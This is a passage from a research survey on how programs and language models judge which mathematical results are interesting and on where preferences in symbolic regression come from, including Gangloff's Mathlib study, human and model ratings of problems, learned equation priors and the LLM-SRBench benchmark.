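| Best of 64 written by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolving the measures clearly helped, most of all when starting from basic arithmetic, where the evolved measures reached well over twice as many items as the best hand-coded one. EvoAbstract, which stores pieces for reuse, did not clearly improve on FunSearch. It beat FunSearch from only one starting point, by 1.57 items, and its four runs there had a standard deviation of 10.5.

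The comparison with HR's measures is less fair than it looks, because evolution selected its measures for their score on the same list that the table uses, while HR's were not tuned this way. The formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues print for novelty gives the share of concepts with the *same* examples, which is high for the least novel concepts. If their program used the formula as printed, the poor result is not evidence about how well novelty works as a measure. Comprehensibility had an advantage, since an introductory textbook is full of ideas that take few steps to build.

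The best measure that EvoAbstract evolved from zero and "next number" is a weighted sum of ten ingredients. The largest weight, 0.2, goes to "influence", the number of other items that an entity came from or led to. Other ingredients score the depth of the entity's construction, whether it has been proved, and the variety of rules used to build it. Several ingredients closely resemble HR's, but their names can be misleading. The "uniqueness" score counts the examples of a concept that are not also counterexamples to it, then divides by the number of examples plus one. Since nothing is both an example and a counterexample, a concept with nine examples scores 0.9 and one with 99 scores 0.99, regardless of how many other concepts share those examples.

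Using such measures, the program started from zero and "next number" and reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. When it started from basic arithmetic, it reached powers and primes. It found few of the listed conjectures. It also rated equality too highly, so it filled its theories with redundant or empty statements such as "if x equals y, then x equals y". By the time it reached primes, its theory was usually too large for it to do much with them.

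The evolved measure is a proxy for fruitfulness, as AM's ratings were, but the reward counts only discoveries that people have already made and listed. HR's observation that odd numbers divisible by their number of divisors are always squares would earn no reward unless someone had put it on the list.

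## Do these measures agree with what mathematicians choose?

EvoAbstract's score came from a list of known mathematics, so it could not show whether people would have picked the same results from everything the program produced. Mathematicians leave evidence of their choices when they name some theorems and not others, or announce some in a paper's introduction and leave the rest for later sections. Gangloff compared several of the programs' measures with choices of this kind. Other researchers have asked people to rate mathematical problems or to explain what makes a theorem interesting.

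### Theorems that people single out

Gangloff started with 237,115 theorems that people wrote for Mathlib, the Lean library, and recorded three ways of singling them out:

- **Marked** theorems are the 3,205 that the notes at the top of a file give as its main results.
- **Listed** theorems appear on at least one of four lists, which include a well-known list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
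- **Named** theorems are the 1,684 whose descriptions call them by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

The groups barely overlap. If you combine any two of them, only 3% to 10% of the theorems belong to both.

For each theorem, Gangloff measured 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how well a language model can predict its wording. Others describe the proof, such as the ratio of its length to the statement's and the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on. One feature measures how widely a proof draws on results from different subfields. If a share pₖ of those results comes from subfield k, the feature is the sum of −pₖ log₂ pₖ over all subfields. A proof that uses only algebra scores 0, while one that takes half its results from algebra and a quarter each from topology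 and analysis scores 1.5.

Gangloff then fitted a weighted sum of the features to each kind of choice and tested it on files left out of the fitting. The test measure was the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a chosen theorem above an unchosen one from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
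| Proof-to-statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| All 15 features and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The proof-to-statement ratio, which Patel and colleagues used as their criterion, does better than guessing but worse than the height of the chain. Combining all the features does better than either, with an AUROC of 0.783. In a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, the average marked theorem would still have about 2,200 of them ranked above it.

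Later use is the weakest predictor in the table of which theorems people single out, and adding it to the 15 features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. One of Gangloff's measures of use was how much a theorem shortens the rest of the library, so people's choices give little support to that test of interest, at least for theorems.

The language model, Qwen2.5-32B from 2024, rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 to 9, without seeing the theorem's name. When Gangloff also showed it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems, and its AUROC was 0.045 higher on listed ones. Gangloff attributes this to the model having information about what people teach and survey, which can't be measured from a statement or proof. Adding the features to this version of the model's score raised the AUROC by 0.014 to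 0.041, so each contains information that the other lacks.

### What the weights reward

Under the fitted weights, a theorem scores higher if its proof is long compared with its statement, rests on a long chain of earlier results and draws on several subfields. It also scores higher if it differs from earlier results and spells out its hypotheses. A longer statement raises the score slightly too, so the weights don't favour brevity. Ranking by statement length alone puts a named theorem above an unnamed one about 65% of the time.

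This is less surprising given that much of Mathlib consists of small lemmas, such as the fact that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. Almost any substantial theorem is long beside them. When Gangloff compared well-known theorems with variants of them, the pattern reversed, and the originals tended to be shorter than both the more general and the weaker variants. A language model wrote the variants, so some of their extra length may be clumsy writing. Still, the reversal is consistent with people liking brevity when the content is nearly the same, a possibility that Inglis and Aberdein's survey of proofs left open.

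Gangloff also tested whether one set of weights could serve for all three kinds of choice. The test compares how far above chance the shared weights and a group's own weights get:

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5).

For marked theorems, this is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that algebraists and probabilists don't differ much on these features. (Weights for a single subfield also have less data behind them, so small differences could go unnoticed.)

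Individual mathematicians differ a little. Gangloff took 500 authors with many papers on arXiv, the online archive of research papers, and looked at which results they stated in their introductions. Gangloff then used each half of an author's papers to estimate separately how that author's weights differed from everyone's. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. So personal taste exists and is fairly stable, but allowing for it improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

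The people behind the three kinds of choice share an education and a canon, as Gangloff acknowledges, so the 91% to 99% is weaker evidence of a common taste than it sounds. Gangloff therefore tried the weights on two other libraries of computer-checked proofs, Metamath's set.mm and HOL Light, using the five features that all three libraries share. For the theorems in set.mm that are on the list of 100 famous theorems, Mathlib's weights had an AUROC of 0.769, almost as good as the 0.778 from weights fitted to set.mm itself. Mathlib's weights also did well on theorems named after people, such as Sylow's.

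These successes are only partly independent. The list of 100 was one of the four lists used to set the Mathlib weights, and the famous theorems named after people are largely the same in every library. Many of the theorems were therefore repeated, although their proofs and the proof languages were new. On results in set.mm with other kinds of names, Mathlib's weights scored 0.416, which is worse than guessing. Most of these results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, a + b = b + a. Their proofs are short and depend on very little, but people name these laws because they refer to them so often.

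### Papers, definitions and close variants

The features are much less predictive outside formal libraries. In 20,144 arXiv papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff tried to predict which results the authors had stated in their introductions. Features of the statement had an AUROC of only 0.529, features of the proof 0.626, and the language model 0.669. Informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated, so a program can't measure how deep or broad they are. The task is also harder because it requires distinguishing a main theorem from the other results in its paper, rather than from thousands of small lemmas.

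The language model might have done well by remembering the papers, so Gangloff tested it on 1,418 papers posted after the model's release. The model's AUROC rose to 0.702. Together, the features and the model predicted which results later papers would cite by number with an AUROC of 0.601. The authors' own choices about whether to put a result in the introduction and whether to call it a theorem or a lemma predicted these citations slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.625.

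Definitions are harder to judge in advance than theorems. For the 2,735 definitions that Mathlib's files mark as main ones, the advance features had an AUROC of 0.609 and the language model 0.549, while later use reached 0.677. This is the reverse of the result for theorems, and it makes sense because people introduce a definition for what it lets them state and prove. The features also couldn't predict which definitions would become popular. Once Gangloff accounted for how often Mathlib used a definition in July 2024, the definition's form added nothing to a prediction of its later use. Measures of this kind are therefore unlikely to be much help to a program that invents concepts, as AM and HR did, until it has tried the concepts out.

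The most serious failure for conjecture generators involves close variants of a theorem. Lagrange proved that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, counting 0 as a square. It follows that every even positive number is a sum of four squares, and that every positive number is a sum of five. Both are true, but nobody would list them among famous theorems. A program that explores mathematics constantly produces such variants and has to choose which version to keep.

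Gangloff had a language model write such variants for 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, and kept only those that another program could prove. After Gangloff removed the trivial variants, the features picked the original in 62% of the groups, compared with 45% for the judging model and 26% for a random choice. But nearly all of this success came from how predictable the statement was from the preceding text in the file. People wrote that text to lead up to the original theorem, so it reveals which statement is the original.

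Without these clues, and with the trivial variants back in, the features identified the original in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. This small advantage didn't carry over to new kinds of variant, because the fitted weights reflected how the language model writes variants rather than what makes the original better. When Gangloff left special cases out of the fitting and also removed the counts of a theorem's arguments, the resulting weights ranked the special case above the original 84% of the time.

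### Does being singled out mean being interesting?

Gangloff treats these choices as evidence of interest, assuming only that the more interesting people find a result, the more likely they are to single it out. The choices are useful evidence because mathematicians made them in the course of their work, not for a study, and because there are far more of them than any survey could collect. Different kinds of choice also have different weaknesses. A famous author's theorem may be more likely to get a name, and an easy theorem may get onto a curriculum because it suits a lecture, but neither fame nor ease should much affect which results a Mathlib file marks as its main ones.

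However, the marked theorems are also imperfect evidence that depth matters, because a file often builds up to its main result through a series of lemmas. The main result then has the longest chain beneath it simply because it comes last, even if the file interests nobody. Gangloff found that a theorem's position in its file adds at most 0.01 to the AUROC once the other features are known, but position could still explain the result, because the height of the chain may already contain the same information. The listed and named theorems are better evidence, since people chose them from all of mathematics, not from one file.

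Important results can also be dull. Researchers often cite a technical lemma because their proofs need it, while an interesting theorem in a little-read paper may get no attention. The choices also don't show people's reasons, since a theorem could be on a list because it is beautiful, useful, surprising or very old. None of the three kinds of choice was about elegance, so the study is evidence about which results people consider important, and only indirectly about which ones they admire.

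### Rating problems from 0 to 100

Asking people directly avoids some of these difficulties. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people online who had studied some college mathematics. Each rated ten of 18 problems for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Most of the problems came from American school competitions or were adapted from problems that did. In one, Lucius counts backwards by sevens from 100, and the solver must find the tenth number, or the fifth in the easier version.

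The researchers gave the same problems to 12 language models, posing each problem to each model up to 20 times. The models were OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, two versions of Meta's Llama 4, three models each from Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen group, and DeepSeek R1.

The models' average ratings matched people's well. The R² between the two, which is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models. When Mishra and colleagues split the participants into two random halves, the R² between the halves' average ratings was 0.72. (A model can exceed this figure because averages from half the participants are noisier than averages from all of them.) The choice of problems probably helped the models, though. For example, the researchers included "What is 28 + 13?" as an obviously dull problem, and it is easy to rate that below a hard algebra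 problem.

The models did worse at matching how much people disagree. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model answers 50 every time. The averages are the same, but matching the people's ratings would mean moving the model's by 30, 0 and 30 points, or 20 on average. Mishra and colleagues measured this distance for every problem. It averaged 9.5 points between random halves of the participants. Between the models and the participants, it averaged 15.6 to 21.9 points for 11 of the 12 models and 12.4 for Mistral 7B, a small and fairly weak model.

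Mistral 7B's better match seems to come mostly from randomness. Its distance rose to 19.0 when the researchers turned down the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Pooling the answers of o3 and three Mistral models brought the distance down to about 9, as close a match as another group of people. But a single person who answered the same question 20 times would also vary less than 63 different people do. The result is a reason not to use one model as a stand-in for a whole population, but not evidence that the model's taste is bad.

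More worryingly, the models tend to treat hard problems as interesting ones. The R² between interest and difficulty averaged 0.47 for individual participants, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5 and between 0.90 and 0.96 for the four models that Mishra and colleagues classed as reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek R1, QwQ and Qwen's "Thinking" model). Noise may explain some of the gap, since one person's single ratings are less steady than a model's repeated ones. But a conjecture generator that uses such a model to rate interest may largely be measuring difficulty, much like Minimo's rule of looking for theorems that it can only just prove.

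Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to rate the importance of 11 possible reasons for finding a problem interesting, such as a surprising result or several very different solutions. The contestants' ratings of each reason ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most of the models gave only one or two different ratings for a reason, even over 50 attempts, and only two of the Mistral models reflected the contestants' spread of opinion well.

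When the contestants judged particular problems, the reasons they ticked most often were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needed no sophisticated theorems, and an elegant solution. This is almost the opposite of the preference for long chains of earlier results in Mathlib. The preferences probably differ because Olympiad problems are meant to be solvable with school mathematics and a clever idea, while a library is partly meant to make deep theorems reachable.

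The smallest part of the study may be the most relevant to discovery programs. Mishra and colleagues asked three of the models to write interesting problems, discarded the faulty ones, and had 30 new participants rate 24 of the rest. People found the problems fairly interesting, with average ratings of about 59 to 63 for each model. But the models were much worse at predicting people's ratings of these problems than of competition problems. The highest correlation was 0.34, which could be due to chance with so few problems. A model used in a conjecture generator would have to judge machine-written statements, so its agreement with people on human-written ones may be a poor guide to how well it would do this.

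All 12 models are now old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (LaHue, Burr and colleagues, 2026) compared one mathematician's scores for 15 machine-written conjectures with those of a more recent model, Gemma-4-31B. The correlation was 0.60, but with so few conjectures the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.85. The model's scores were on average 0.16 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores measured quality, including clarity, plausibility and relevance to a known theorem, so they cover more than interest.

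### What experts say about geometry

Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, list eight measures that programs have used to filter theorems, and point out that nobody had validated them against experts' views. They planned a series of surveys to do this. The first asks mathematics teachers and researchers to recall when they have called a geometry theorem interesting. It then asks for at least five interesting theorems and five uninteresting ones, with adjectives to explain each choice. The second would ask a different group of experts whether particular theorems are interesting and whether the characteristics from the first survey are the reason.

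Quaresma and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible theorem-generating program, whether it will produce interesting theorems. The proof applies Rice's theorem, which covers any property of a program's output that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever prints the number 7. The result therefore isn't specific to interest, and it doesn't stop a program from rating theorems one at a time. They go too far when they conclude that no deterministic program can find interesting theorems, since a program that only printed Pythagoras's theorem would have found one.

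Quaresma and Graziani's 2026 analysis of survey responses reports six dimensions of interest, according to Gangloff. The table pairs each dimension with the nearest of Gangloff's measures and gives the result when Gangloff tested that measure on Mathlib's theorems.

| What experts mentioned | Nearest measure | Result in Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity and clarity | Short statement | People tended to choose longer statements |
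| Surprise | Wording that a language model finds hard to predict | People tended to choose more predictable statements |
| Conceptual depth | Height of the chain of earlier results | The best single guide to marked theorems |
| Usefulness | Later use in other proofs | Weak alone, and added nothing to the other features |
| Aesthetic value | None | Not tested |
| Historical or pedagogical relevance | None, though a language model knows the canon | The model did best on listed theorems |

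Only depth clearly agrees with what mathematicians choose. Some of the measures are poor translations of what the experts said, so the disagreement doesn't show that they misdescribed their own taste. A theorem can be surprising because of what it asserts, even if its wording is ordinary. Famous theorems may also be easy for a language model to predict because its training text probably states them many times. And a geometry theorem may seem "simple" because its picture is easy to grasp, which has little to do with the number of symbols in its formal statement.

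### What mathematicians change in machine proofs

AI systems now prove important theorems, and mathematicians' revisions of those proofs are another kind of evidence. Each revision gives two proofs of the same result to compare, which Inglis and Aberdein's survey and the choices in Mathlib could not.

Mathematicians recently worked through a machine's result on the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in 2026. Nine mathematicians then wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and Gangloff describes the counterexample as since "checked and digested by mathematicians". The counterexample uses ideas from number theory about class field towers, all of which, in hindsight, were already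 in the literature. Connecting a new argument with known ideas makes it easier to understand, whether or not it shortens the proof.

This fits Avigad's argument in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that the goals of mathematics include understanding as well as true statements. But people also simplify a proof to make errors easier to find, so a revision isn't always a matter of taste. Better evidence would come from asking many experts what they want changed. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, describes a plan for experts to meet for two days and grade machine proofs much as journal referees do, with grades such as accepted without revisions or accepted with minor revisions.

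Even a large cut in the length of a Lean proof is very weak evidence that the new version is more elegant, although a program can count the lines exactly. The same is true of the major proofs that machines already write in Lean. Gangloff notes that Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely on its own.

One reason is that a Lean proof can become shorter without anyone having a new idea. If a proof repeats a 100-line argument in 1,000 places, those repetitions take 100,000 lines. Stating the argument once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time reduces this to about 1,100. The mathematics is the same, and a human reader would probably have skipped the repetitions. Length also depends on the library, because a proof can cite a Mathlib theorem in one line but may have to build everything from the beginning in a field that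 Mathlib doesn't cover.

Lean's automatic commands can even make the less elegant proof the shorter one. A user can prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 with a single command that tells Lean to do the addition. Pairing numbers from opposite ends takes several lines, because the user has to explain the pairing and show that it covers every number once. People admire the pairing because it shows why the total is 50 × 101 and also works for the numbers up to a million.

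Computer proofs in geometry raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Quaresma and Graziani (2023), in *Measuring the Readability of Geometric Proofs*, found limitations in two existing criteria for how readable such a proof is and proposed a new one based on geometrography, a system Émile Lemoine devised in the nineteenth century to count the elementary steps in a ruler-and-compass construction. A count of steps reflects a reader's effort better than a count of lines, but it still gives a routine step the same weight as an ingenious one.

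## Which machine preferences come from people, and which from the search?

When a program and a physicist prefer the same formula, someone may have built the physicist's preference into the program. This inherited bias can produce the same ranking as a novel bias from the search itself, so tracing a preference requires examining how people set up the program, then changing one part of the set-up at a time.

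### Choices made before the search starts

The operator set is the easiest inherited bias to find, because users type it in. In an example from Sousa and colleagues, tanh(φ), a smooth S-shaped curve, has two nodes if the operator set includes tanh, but 13 if the program has to build it from exponentials and arithmetic. Mathematicians gave this combination of exponentials a short name because they kept needing it. A program that includes tanh therefore counts the curve as simple partly because people use it often.

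The choice of test problems is a less visible human influence. The standard test is the set of 100 equations from Feynman's lectures, and some programs, including AI Feynman, were tuned on it. Those equations are mostly products and quotients. Multiplication and division make up about 34% of their symbols, and addition and subtraction only about 6%. A program that is poor at finding sums would lose little on this test, and tuning a program to solve more of these equations fits it to the kinds of formulas found in a physics textbook.

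### Priors learned from published equations

Some researchers build in human preferences on purpose. The prior that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use counts operations. It gives a formula f the probability

P(f) ∝ exp[−Σ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)],

where nₒ is the number of times operation o appears in the formula, and the sum runs over all operations. The weights αₒ and βₒ make formulas drawn from the prior use each operation as often as a collection of published formulas does, with the same amount of variation. Suppose, for illustration, that a sine has α = 2 and β = 0.5. One sine then costs 2.5 nats, which makes a formula about 12 times less plausible. Two cost 6 nats, so the second costs more than the first.

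The collection came from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. The list includes only equations that people thought important enough to name, so the prior reflects their choices as well as the form of physical laws.

This prior ignores how the operations are arranged, so it treats nested sines like a sum of sines. In *Priors for symbolic regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) therefore adapted a method that early language software used to predict the next word. Their model estimates how probable each symbol is given the symbol directly above it in the expression tree. They fitted it to 161 equations: the 100 from Feynman, 20 from other physics textbooks and 41 from Wikipedia.

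The model must assign a probability to combinations that never occur in the collection. Suppose the collection contains 20 sines, with a multiplication sign directly inside 12 of them and a variable directly inside the other eight. Simple counting would give a sine inside a sine a probability of zero, ruling it out. The model instead lowers the observed shares slightly and divides the freed probability among the unseen symbols, according to how common each one is overall. If it sets aside 5% and sines get a fiftieth of that, a sine inside a sine has a probability of 0.1%, which is a penalty of 6.9 nats. This is called a Katz back-off model because it "backs off" from the pair of symbols to the single symbol when the pair is absent from the collection.

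Bartlett and colleagues used this prior to re-rank the formulas for the expansion of the universe. With the usual penalty on structure, the best formula for the supernova data was θ₀xˣ, and the Friedmann equation came 37th. With the learned prior, the Friedmann equation rose to fourth, partly because the new ranking merges equivalent formulas, and none of the top four contained xˣ. The model had not memorized the Friedmann equation, which was not among the 161 examples, but had learned that physicists often add whole-number powers and hardly ever raise a variable to itself.

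The prior also acquired preferences with no physical meaning. It made x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ about 1.5 times as plausible as x(2x + 1/x) × θ₀, although the two describe the same curves. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a different collection could reverse this preference.

Their tests on artificial data show when such a prior helps. One data set came from 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), which rises quickly and then levels off, as many physical quantities do. With the learned prior, the program needed fewer measurements to identify this formula. Another data set came from √x. The program always chose the right formula when it used the standard description length, but with the learned prior it often ranked √x third, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the collection.

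Desmond writes that the hope behind this method is that the collected equations are relevant to the problem at hand, and that whatever made them successful shows up in how often certain operations occur together. Neither is certain. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, notes that Bartlett and colleagues tested the prior only on a limited list of enumerated formulas, and calls for more experiments.

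### A pattern in physicists' formulas

If the operations in published equations follow a pattern set by nature, learning it should help a program find new laws, but if the pattern comes from how people write, learning it would mostly teach the program to write like a physicist. In *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics*, Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern in four collections: the 100 Feynman equations, 78 named equations from Wikipedia, 71 proposed formulas for the energy that drove cosmic inflation, and 852 formulas from *The Cambridge Handbook of Physics Formulas*.

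They counted every symbol and ranked them by frequency. In ordinary language, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word appears half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. Symbols in physics become rare much faster. In three of the collections, the frequency of the symbol at rank r is roughly proportional to e^(−r/3), so each symbol is about 72% as common as the one before it. The table compares the handbook with this exponential law, scaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

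| Rank | Symbol | Share in the handbook | Share by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variables | 27% | 28% |
| 2 | Multiplication | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | Numbers | 13% | 15% |
| 4 | Division | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | Constants such as c and π | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| 6 | Squaring | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 7 | Addition | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 8 | Subtraction | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 9 | Square root | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | Change of sign | 1.4% | 1.4% |

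For comparison, Constantin and colleagues generated 100 collections of random formulas with the same range of lengths as the Feynman equations. They drew a random tree shape for each formula and filled each node with a random symbol that takes as many inputs as the node has branches. About a third of the symbols in long random formulas are functions of one input, such as sines and square roots, compared with less than a seventh in the three general physics collections. Random formulas also use addition as often as multiplication, while the Feynman equations use multiplication more than eight times as often.

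This baseline shows, unsurprisingly, that physicists use some symbols more often than others, but it doesn't show why. Constantin and colleagues discuss two explanations, which could both be partly right.

Nature may constrain the formulas, because both sides of an equation must have the same units. Multiplication and division are the usual way to make them match. An exponential or a sine needs an input without units, which physicists have to construct from other quantities, so such functions should be rarer.

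The way people communicate may also have shaped the pattern. People reuse familiar forms and give short names to expressions they need often. Their choice of units matters too. Cosmologists who study inflation usually use units in which most physical constants equal one, which removes many multiplication signs from their formulas.

The inflation collection seems to me the best evidence for the second explanation. Its 71 formulas all describe the same quantity, so at most a few can be close to the truth, and nature can't have selected the rest. Yet they follow almost the same pattern, with frequencies roughly proportional to e^(−r/4). The evidence isn't conclusive, because theorists derived many of these formulas from established physics and could have carried over a pattern that comes from nature.

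Constantin and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a genetic programming system evolves formulas for real phenomena with accuracy as the only goal. If the evolved formulas followed the same pattern, human communication could not be the whole explanation. They write that preliminary experiments support this, but give no details. The result would depend on the operator set and which formulas the search reaches easily, so a convincing test would need several operator sets and search methods.

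### Language models and remembered laws

A language model's training data contains far more equations than any of these collections. If someone describes two masses and the distance between them and asks for the force, the model can write Newton's law without using the data. This makes textbook equations a poor test of discovery. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saw signs of such recall when a language model worked on the Feynman equations. Its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, instead of falling gradually as it would in a real search.

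LLM-SRBench has two sets of problems meant to prevent this. For the first, LSR-Transform, Shojaee and colleagues took the Feynman equations and swapped the output with one of the inputs. Newton's law, for example, could become a formula for the distance:

r = √(Gm₁m₂/F).

This form describes the same physics with eight nodes instead of the usual form's nine, but textbooks rarely print it. Shojaee and colleagues kept the new equations within the original range of node counts and removed those that a language model could solve without data, which left 111 problems.

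The second set, LSR-Synth, combines familiar terms with invented ones. A formula for the speed of a chemical reaction might contain the standard term −kA², where A is a concentration, along with an unusual one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). A language model proposed the terms, and two experts checked that the resulting problems were plausible. The set contains 128 problems in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science.

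The benchmark scores accuracy and form separately. A formula has the right form if it is mathematically equivalent to the true one, apart from the values of the constants. GPT-4o judged equivalence, and agreed with human judges in 94.6% of 130 sampled cases. The table gives results on LSR-Transform for programs that used the small model GPT-4o-mini.

| Program | Predictions within 10% | Right form |
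|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | 39.6% | 31.5% |
| LaSR | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| SGA | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Language model without data | 6.3% | 7.2% |

In LLM-SR, the language model writes the candidate formulas. LaSR leaves much of the search to PySR's genetic programming and uses the language model to suggest general ideas. LaSR fitted more of the data sets, but LLM-SR found the human form five times as often. One would expect this if the language model had inherited a preference for the kinds of formulas people write. However, with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the two programs found the human form almost equally often, and on the materials problems in LSR-Synth, LaSR found the right form more often than LLM-SR (28% versus 20%).

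Shojaee and colleagues also compared rewritten and original equations with equal node counts. Programs did much worse on the rewritten ones, even for formulas of 15 nodes or fewer. Familiarity with the originals is a likely reason, since the two sets were equally simple by this measure. But swapping the variables also changes the data and can introduce roots, which may make a formula harder for any program to find. Running a search without a language model on both sets would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

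Accuracy has improved quickly since then. *InsightSR* (2026) reports predictions within 10% on 80% of the LSR-Transform problems, and exact recovery of 95% of the original Feynman equations. *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.5% on LSR-Transform under a stricter rule that counts every test point, and 79.1% on LSR-Synth with predictions within 1%. Progress on form is less evident. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that every method it compared found the right form in fewer than 10% of cases, as judged by GPT-5. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 31.5% from 2025, which came from a different judge.

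The high accuracy scores may also be weak evidence of what language models can do. The program by Li, Zhang and colleagues combines a language model with a library of numerical tools, such as routines that fit particular families of equations. Without the tools, the model solved none of the LSR-Synth problems. The researchers also ran the tools in a fixed order without a language model, choosing the final formula by the same rule. This solved 77.5% of the problems in each of LSR-Transform and LSR-Synth, matching the full program on LSR-Transform.

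The tools could still carry inherited bias. GPT-5.5, a larger language model, had written new tools after seeing which problems from these two sets the program failed on. Before that, the tools alone solved 6.3% of LSR-Transform. So GPT-5.5's knowledge of equations probably shaped the tools, and that influence remained after the language model was removed.

Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, found that a conventional search with a fixed vocabulary of operations, and no information about what the variables meant, covered most of the LSR-Synth problems. Formulas proposed by language models rarely solved a problem that the search could not. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the invented terms prevent a model from reciting a complete law, but a program can still succeed without any scientific knowledge.

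A language model can also influence a search without proposing the final formula. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models can choose PySR's operator set, forbid certain nestings and supply starting formulas. Someone who saw only the output might attribute the result to genetic programming, although much of the preference came from text that people wrote.

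Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, object that most programs bring in scientific knowledge only implicitly, through operator sets, artificial training formulas or instructions to a language model. Their program uses explicit rules that human experts have checked. For instance, a formula for bacterial growth should show growth slowing at extreme temperatures. The program tolerates violations early in the search and penalizes them more heavily later. The rules are still a bias inherited from people, but a researcher can read them or switch one off to see what changes.

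### Preferences that nobody chose

Genetic programming tends to produce longer and longer formulas, a problem called bloat. One common explanation is that parts of a formula with no effect protect it from harmful changes. If half of a formula's nodes lie in a branch that is multiplied by zero, half of all random changes to it do nothing, whereas almost any change to a compact formula with the same predictions would make it worse. The bloated formula therefore leaves more undamaged copies and spreads, even though it fits no better. People add size penalties partly to counter this, so a preference for short formulas that comes from people often works against a preference for long ones that comes from the search.

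A search can also hide a simple law behind spare constants. In one task in the 2022 symbolic regression competition, the true formula was

(0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1) / (0.2x₁² + 0.2x₂² + 1).

De Franca and colleagues report that the program Operon came very close. Its numerator was right apart from small differences in the constants, but its denominator was

(0.2x₁² + 1) × √(1 + 0.19x₂²/(0.2x₁² + 1)) × √(1 + 0.21x₂²/(0.2x₁² + 1)).

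If 0.19 and 0.21 were both 0.2, the two square roots would be equal, and their product would be the expression inside them. Multiplying that by 0.2x₁² + 1 gives 0.2x₁² + 0.2x₂² + 1, the true denominator. The program fitted two separate constants where one was enough, and they came out slightly different, so the square roots no longer simplified. This has little effect on predictions. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, the two denominators differ by less than 0.1%. But a reader would see a much more complicated law, and an automatic check for the exact formula would mark it wrong.

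The square roots probably come from a safeguard against dividing by zero. Some programs replace a/b with a/√(1 + b²), which is always defined, and Operon's square roots have exactly this form. De Franca and colleagues suggest that substitutes like this make ratios of polynomials hard to find. A programmer would have chosen the substitute to prevent errors, not to express a view about what laws of nature look like.

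Searches that work by small changes may also favour formulas that are easy to reach, as in Cranmer's example of x × x − x × x, which a single mutation can turn into something useful. Another competition task tested a version of this. The true formula was a sum of five terms in the variables x₁ to x₅, and the data also included a noisy, ready-made copy of each term. PySR's best answer on the hardest version was

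x₁₀ + 1.53x₂x₃ + 1.23x₄² + x₆ + x₉.

The program built two terms correctly from the original variables and used the noisy copies for the other three. Picking x₆ takes one step, while building 0.77x₁x₂ takes several, and the partly built versions may not improve the fit. x₆ is also shorter, with one node instead of five. De Franca and colleagues attribute results like this to the programs' preference for simplicity, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether the size penalty or the difficulty of the search was responsible.

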